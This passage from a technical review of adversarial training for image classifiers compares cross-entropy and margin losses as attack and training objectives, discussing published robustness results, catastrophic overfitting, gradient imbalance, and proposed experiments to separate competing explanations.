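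An experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations by training one WRN-28-10 with BETA and another with a single margin attack, then running the stronger test and Square Attack on both. If the BETA network lost about three points between 40-step margin PGD and the stronger test, as the cross-entropy network did, the single target would be the main problem in the grid. If it lost about six, the favourable results for BETA-AT would probably be due more to the smaller network or the weaker tests.

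## Why the stronger test-time loss need not be the better training loss

In PGD-AT, Gowal and colleagues got their most robust networks by training on cross-entropy attacks. On a trained network, however, attacks that use the margin loss or related losses usually find more errors than cross-entropy attacks.

### Margin losses as test-time attacks

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, 2026) attacked networks that Wang and colleagues had trained with TRADES. They ran APGD for 100 steps at a budget of 8/255 and varied the loss. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

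| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy first, then DLR | DLR first, then cross-entropy | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 69.55 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 73.48 | 71.61 | 71.01 | 72.88 | 70.73 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 43.01 | 38.81 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.12 | 43.92 | 43.14 | 47.19 | 42.70 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 67.51 | 64.02 |
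| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 36.45 | 31.28 |

DLR, the rescaled margin loss in AutoAttack, beat cross-entropy on every network. Its lead was about 2 points on the ten-class datasets and between 4 and 5 points on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The larger lead is consistent with how the losses are defined, since with more classes an input can have a higher cross-entropy and still be classified correctly.

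The mixed attack uses cross-entropy only for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop, and DLR for the rest. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, this lowered robust accuracy by another 0.6 points. The reverse order was weaker than plain DLR on all six networks, though still stronger than plain cross-entropy. Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy is the better loss for starting an attack and DLR for finishing it. Some of the gain may come from a different step schedule, because APGD uses past loss values to decide when to halve its step, and the starting cross-entropy value is not on the DLR scale.

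A refined version first takes a few steps that push the image away from an unlikely class, then continues with DLR. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, it reached 70.74 percent in 1,372 seconds. The targeted attack, which runs once for each of several wrong classes, took 9,897 seconds to reach 70.73 percent.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compared four losses on 29 leading networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. Their own proposal, the probability margin, subtracts softmax probabilities instead of logits:

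$$\ell_{\text{PM}} = \max_{i\ne y} p_i - p_y .$$

With 100 steps of PGD or APGD, it was stronger than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every network. Its lead over the best of those three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points.

The logit margin was less dependable. It beat cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR networks. On the 11 ImageNet networks, however, cross-entropy was stronger on three under PGD and on six under APGD, always by less than half a point. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the number of classes cannot be the only factor in the margin's advantage.

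The probability margin's gradient suggests why it did better. If $r$ is the strongest rival, the weight on the logit gradient of any other wrong class $i$ is

$$p_i\,(p_y - p_r),$$

and the weight on the rival is $p_r(1+p_y-p_r)$. While the network is confident and correct, $p_y-p_r$ is large and the attack pushes up all the wrong classes. At the decision boundary the difference is zero, and the attack pushes up only the strongest rival. With probabilities of 0.90 for the true class and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for the others, the rival gets 69 percent of the upward push, compared with 50 percent under cross-entropy. In the ten-logit example from earlier, where the true class is barely ahead, its share is about 96 percent, compared with 62.

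The full attack of Xie and colleagues first raises $p_r$ alone or lowers $p_y$ alone, depending on the restart, and then maximizes the whole probability margin. As written, their algorithm starts by lowering $p_y$ when run with one restart. That gives the same gradient signs as cross-entropy, so this attack too starts with cross-entropy and finishes with a margin. It came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 networks, and on the CIFAR-10 networks it took about 3 percent of AutoAttack's running time.

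Margin attacks are also stronger after a few steps. Uesato and colleagues reported in 2018 that they converge faster, and an ablation by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, supports this. On a TRADES network, PGD with cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy to 56.70 percent after 10 steps and 55.61 percent after 100, while PGD with the logit margin reduced it to 55.04 percent after 10.

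Their own attack, the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA), climbs

$$\max_{i\ne y}p_i(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda\,\lVert p(x')-p(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The extra term grows with any change in the prediction, and its weight $\lambda$ falls from 50 to zero over the first 25 steps. Like the KL loss, it doesn't use the label and reinforces whatever change the attack has already made. After 100 steps, accuracy was 53.29 percent under GAMA and 53.94 percent under PGD on the probability margin alone.

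### From finding errors to training on them

The margin loss's good results at ten attack steps, the usual number in adversarial training, do not establish that it is the better inner loss, because test-time comparisons attack a fixed network. The networks of Wang and colleagues and the TRADES network of Sriramanan and colleagues had not trained on margin attacks, so their results don't show how a network responds when it trains on such attacks in every batch.

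The gain in errors found is also small. In the ten-step comparison above, the margin lowered robust accuracy by 1.66 points, a net gain of about one image in sixty. On nearly all the other images, either both attacks find an error or neither does, but they may still return different perturbations, and the learner computes its weight gradient at those perturbations. The margin's effect on training could therefore depend mostly on images where it is no better at finding errors.

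Sriramanan and colleagues argue that the amount of data limits multi-step training, whereas the strength of the attack limits single-step training, so a stronger attack may bring little benefit in multi-step training. The results of Gowal and colleagues fit this argument, since extra images helped PGD-AT far more than extra attack steps did. A shortage of data could explain why the margin loss did not help PGD-AT, but not why it made PGD-AT worse.

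### Unguarded rival classes

A margin attack targets whichever wrong class is strongest, so the learner may be trained too little against the others. This could happen because, when cross-entropy is the outer loss, the update lowers each wrong class's logit in proportion to its probability. In the earlier three-class example, the margin attack ended at probabilities of (0.47, 0.52, 0.003) and the cross-entropy attack at (0.36, 0.32, 0.32). Training on the margin attack's image therefore pushes down the second class and barely affects the third, while training on the cross-entropy attack's image pushes both down equally.

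Training attacks each image again in every epoch, so if the third class has become easy to reach, a margin attack should target it the next time and correct this neglect. The explanation therefore requires classes that are easy to reach but that the attack misses. Mianjy and Arora's example has such a class, which trails at the clean image but overtakes the true class after a small move in the right direction.

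The test-time results show that such oversights occur on real networks. Targeted DLR found errors on 0.9 percent more of the CIFAR-10 test images than untargeted DLR on the larger network, and on 2.2 percent more of the SVHN images. Part of that difference comes from the targeted attack's extra computation, but using one broad first gradient also recovered much of it without adding computation.

The idea that training on such attacks leaves classes unguarded is still conjecture. BETA-AT's better results fit this explanation, but the other differences between the two studies could also explain them. The scores from Gowal and colleagues' stronger test combine its three attacks, so we cannot tell from them whether the extra errors went to neglected classes.

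### Adaptation to the training attack

A model can lower its loss on attacked images by becoming more robust, or by changing its loss surface so that the attack stops finding the worst images. The evidence is strongest for the second outcome, and the clearest case is training with a single attack step.

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse in robustness during single-step training. Accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under the training attack stays high or keeps rising. Robust overfitting is slower and milder, and it occurs in multi-step training too. Sriramanan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method and got these results:

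| Test | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.89 |
| One-step attack, as in training | 96.94 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.38 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.00 |

The network was more accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so the one-step perturbation had become a help to it.

A single step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear across the box. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* measures the departure from linearity as

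$$\xi = \big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \langle\delta,\nabla_x\ell(x)\rangle\,\big| ,$$

the difference between the true loss at the perturbed image and the loss that the slope at the clean image predicts. In single-step training, $\xi$ jumped in the same epoch in which robust accuracy collapsed. In TRADES it stayed negligible throughout. The timing doesn't prove that curvature causes the collapse, but a sharply curved surface would make a one-step attack miss, as the collapsed networks require.

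Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, look for the cause of catastrophic overfitting in the gradient. In their experiments, a WRN-28-10 collapsed under single-step training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but remained stable with a Euclidean budget of 32/255. When they trained with norms between these two, models trained with norms close to L-infinity were more robust at first but collapsed later, while those trained with norms closer to the Euclidean avoided the collapse but were less robust.

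They propose that the collapse happens when a few pixels carry most of the gradient and the attack nevertheless moves every pixel by the full budget. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ components, they measure concentration by

$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\Big(\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\Big)^2,\qquad \cos\theta=\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the sign step. $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is roughly the number of components that matter. If a quarter of CIFAR-10's 3,072 components carried nearly all the gradient in equal parts, the angle would be about 60 degrees, and most of the sign step would move pixels to which the loss barely responds. Their remedy chooses the norm for each gradient according to its concentration. They note that the basic mechanism remains unclear despite many proposed fixes, among them random starts and penalties that keep the gradient aligned.

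Ten-step attacks are much harder to evade completely, but the masking gap that Gowal and colleagues measured suggests that a milder form of the same adaptation survives. An experiment by Sriramanan and colleagues points the same way. Their method, TR-GAT, keeps the TRADES outer loss and alternates two ten-step attacks, the usual KL attack in one iteration and a version of GAMA in the next. On CIFAR-10 it compared with TRADES as follows, in percent:

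| Network | Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.73 | 52.39 | 48.75 |
| ResNet-18 | TR-GAT | 81.32 | 53.37 | 49.62 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92 | 55.79 | 53.18 |
| WRN-34-10 | TR-GAT | 83.58 | 57.07 | 53.32 |

On the larger network, a lead of 1.28 points under PGD shrank to 0.14 under AutoAttack. On the ResNet-18, 0.87 of the 0.98 points remained, so the pattern is suggestive at most. Alternating the two attacks also worked better than using GAMA in every iteration. Training against two different attacks may make it harder for the network to adapt to either, but Sriramanan and colleagues do not test that idea. TR-GAT also changes the optimiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin. Each step moves the perturbation part of the way towards the corner that the gradient signs indicate, which makes short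 attacks stronger.

Models are known to adapt to their training attacks in one-step training. For ten-step margin attacks, the size of the masking gap is good indirect evidence that they do so too. We can only conjecture why the margin loss would cause more adaptation than cross-entropy, but a loss that involves only two logits at a time may be easier to distort.

### Imbalanced gradients

The margin's gradient is $\nabla z_r-\nabla z_y$. If one term is much larger than the other, it determines the sign of the gradient at almost every pixel. Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients and designed the Margin Decomposition attack to get around it.

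Imbalance does no harm if the logits are linear in the pixels. The sign of the full gradient is then the best step, whatever the sizes of its parts. It becomes a problem when the larger gradient is also the less reliable one. Suppose the attack moves the image along one direction by an amount $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The true class's logit falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, the rival's logit only ripples, and the margin is

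$$M(\delta) = -0.5 + \delta - 0.5\sin(10\delta).$$

At the clean image the ripple has a slope of −5 and the steady trend a slope of 1, so the margin's gradient points to the left. An attack with small steps climbs to $\delta\approx-0.14$ and stops with a margin of −0.15, so the network still answers correctly. An attack that first lowered the true class's logit and ignored the rival would reach $\delta=1$, where the margin is 0.77 and the network is wrong. A large step or a lucky random start could also escape the ripple.

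Margin Decomposition works on this principle, maximizing a single term of the margin in its first stage and the whole margin in its second. Xie and colleagues found it stronger than PGD on the logit margin for all 29 networks, by 0.7 to 2.0 points. This suggests that something like imbalance weakens margin attacks on fully trained networks, though the two attacks also differ in their step schedules.

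The unguarded-classes explanation would also account for this result. An attack that starts by lowering the true class's logit doesn't target a particular rival class at first. By the time the second stage picks one, the image has changed, and the strongest rival may be a different class. A first stage on $z_y$ alone therefore fixes both problems, so its success is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

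No direct evidence connects imbalance to training. It could arise as a model adapts to a margin attack, since making one logit's gradient large and uninformative would weaken the attack. Cross-entropy would be less affected if the uninformative gradients of different rival logits partly cancelled in its weighted average. But its gradient also contains $\nabla z_y$, so this cancellation would not help if the uninformative gradient came from the true class's logit.

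### Training with one attack step

If the margin has an advantage in training, it should be largest when the attack has only one step. Suppose the logits are nearly linear across the box. A sign step of size $\varepsilon$ on the margin then raises the strongest rival's lead by

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla(z_r-z_y)\rVert_1 ,$$

which is the most that any perturbation in the box can achieve for that rival. A cross-entropy step divides its effort among all the rivals and raises this lead by the same amount or less. The finding that cross-entropy is the better first step does not contradict this. With 99 steps still to come, an attack can afford to keep several classes in play, but a one-step attack has no chance to narrow them down.

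With two classes, the two losses are equivalent for PGD, so switching between them cannot prevent catastrophic overfitting. Any benefit from switching must come from how the loss treats additional classes.

Sriramanan and colleagues stress how much single-step training depends on the initial gradient, but their single-step method, Guided Adversarial Training (GAT), does not use the margin. They wanted the attack and the learner to share a loss, and they consider cross-entropy the better training objective. The attack in GAT starts from random noise of ±4/255 at each pixel value, takes one step of 8/255, and clips the result to the box. In alternate iterations the step climbs

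$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(x',y)+\lambda\,\lVert p(x')-p(x)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

and in the others it climbs cross-entropy alone. The outer loss has the same form, except that its cross-entropy term uses the clean image, which makes it resemble TRADES with a squared distance in place of KL.

On a ResNet-18, GAT reached 80.49 percent clean accuracy and 47.30 percent under AutoAttack. Fast adversarial training, a one-step method that uses only cross-entropy with a random start, reached 82.83 and 43.12 percent, and PGD-AT reached 82.67 and 44.57 percent. GAT's gain over the one-step baseline under AutoAttack is large, but its outer loss changed along with the attack, so the attack's contribution is unclear. GAT's accuracy was also 5.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, compared with 3.3 points for fast adversarial training. A wide gap can therefore appear without a margin attack, which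 favours adaptation as a general cause over something specific to the margin.

The method in the local-linearization paper, SEAT, does use the margin. From a uniform random start, its attack takes one step of 1.25 times the budget to increase the margin plus a multiple of $\xi$, so it looks for images where the loss is both high and far from linear. The learner minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed image plus the same linearity term. A further option, flooding, stops the cross-entropy from falling below a set level. The networks were PreAct ResNet-18s, and the PGD test used 50 steps with ten restarts. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows, in percent:

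| Training method | Attack steps | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM (random start, cross-entropy) | 1 | 78.0 | 45.1 | 41.5 |
| GAT | 1 | 75.9 | 43.4 | 39.0 |
| GradAlign (aligned gradients) | 2 | 79.5 | 46.8 | 44.1 |
| SEAT | 1 | 79.4 | 49.6 | 44.3 |
| SEAT with flooding | 1 | 78.9 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| PGD-AT | 7 | 78.0 | 43.9 | 43.4 |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.0 | 49.0 | 46.4 |

Under PGD, SEAT with flooding beat every other method, including ten-step TRADES. Under AutoAttack it fell behind TRADES, and plain SEAT's lead over GradAlign shrank from 2.8 points to 0.2. GAT's 39.0 percent here is far below the 47.30 percent that Sriramanan and colleagues reported in a different setup with more epochs. Single-step results therefore seem to depend heavily on the training recipe.

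An ablation removed one component at a time from SEAT with flooding. Its PGD figures come from a different test run, so they can't be compared with those above.

| Version | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.08 | 45.8 |
| Without the proposed attack | 50.20 | 44.3 |
| Without the linearity term | 46.06 | 42.2 |
| Without flooding | 50.66 | 44.3 |

Removing the attack lowered robust accuracy by 3.9 points under PGD and 1.5 under AutoAttack. But that attack combines the margin with the linearity term, so the drop doesn't show how much the margin contributed. The row without the linearity term is more informative because it pairs a one-step margin attack with a cross-entropy learner that uses flooding. It reaches 42.2 percent under AutoAttack, only 0.7 points above RS-FGSM, which attacks with cross-entropy and has no flooding. Flooding alone added 1.5 points in the full method,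 so the margin may have contributed nothing under AutoAttack. Catastrophic overfitting did not occur without the linearity term, but it did not occur with RS-FGSM in this comparison either, so there is no sign that the margin prevents it.

The paper swaps the margin for cross-entropy directly only in the loss-surface plots discussed earlier, which come with no accuracy figures. Some of its accuracy figures also conflict. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so a network's accuracy under AutoAttack should not exceed its accuracy under Square Attack. But the paper reports 43.4 percent under AutoAttack and 37.9 percent under Square Attack for PGD-AT, and 41.5 and 0 percent for RS-FGSM. These figures probably come from different training runs or different versions of Square Attack. For RS-FGSM, the most likely reason is that one of the runs had collapsed.

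The claim that margin attacks help single-step training therefore rests on a reasonable geometric argument, some plots, and an ablation that does not isolate the effect of the loss.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

BETA-AT's extra computation would complicate a comparison with a single margin attack. A design that needs less computation would run one attack per image against a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack would pick class $t$ at its starting point with probability $p_t/(1-p_y)$, then use all ten steps to increase $z_t-z_y$. Each attack would concentrate on one wrong class, as the margin attack does. Averaged over many epochs, the classes would be chosen in proportion to the weights that cross-entropy gives them at the starting point.

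This could be one of several inner losses in a single experiment that keeps PGD-AT's outer loss, the WRN-28-10, ten attack steps and the training data fixed. The others would be cross-entropy, the plain margin, the margin with its two gradients rescaled to equal size before subtraction, and cross-entropy for the first three steps followed by the margin. Each needs several random seeds and a checkpoint chosen under a strong attack. The explanations predict different results:

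| Explanation | Change to the margin attack that should close the deficit | What to look for in the margin-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded rival classes | Random targets | The extra errors that targeted attacks find lie in classes that the untargeted margin attack did not pursue |
| Adaptation to the attack | Alternating with a different attack, as in TR-GAT | Square Attack, or perturbations made on another network, cause errors that gradient attacks miss |
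| Imbalanced gradients | Rescaled gradients | One logit's gradient is much larger than the other's, and attacks that start with one term find more errors |

Starting with cross-entropy should help under both the unguarded-classes and the imbalance explanations, so it would not distinguish between them, but it is the easiest change to make and the test-time results favour it. If rescaling removed the deficit, adaptation could still be the underlying cause, because the imbalance may develop during training in response to the attack. Measuring the ratio of the two gradients after every epoch, in networks trained with cross-entropy and with the margin, would show whether the imbalance develops in this way.

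For single-step training, it would be enough to cross the attack loss (cross-entropy or margin) with the linearity term (present or absent), keeping the start, step size, outer loss and number of epochs the same. Collapse varies from run to run, so each cell needs at least five seeds, and the results should include the number of collapsed runs as well as average accuracy under AutoAttack. Repeating the comparison on two CIFAR-10 classes without the linearity term would serve as a control, because any consistent difference between the losses there would point to numerical error or a bug.
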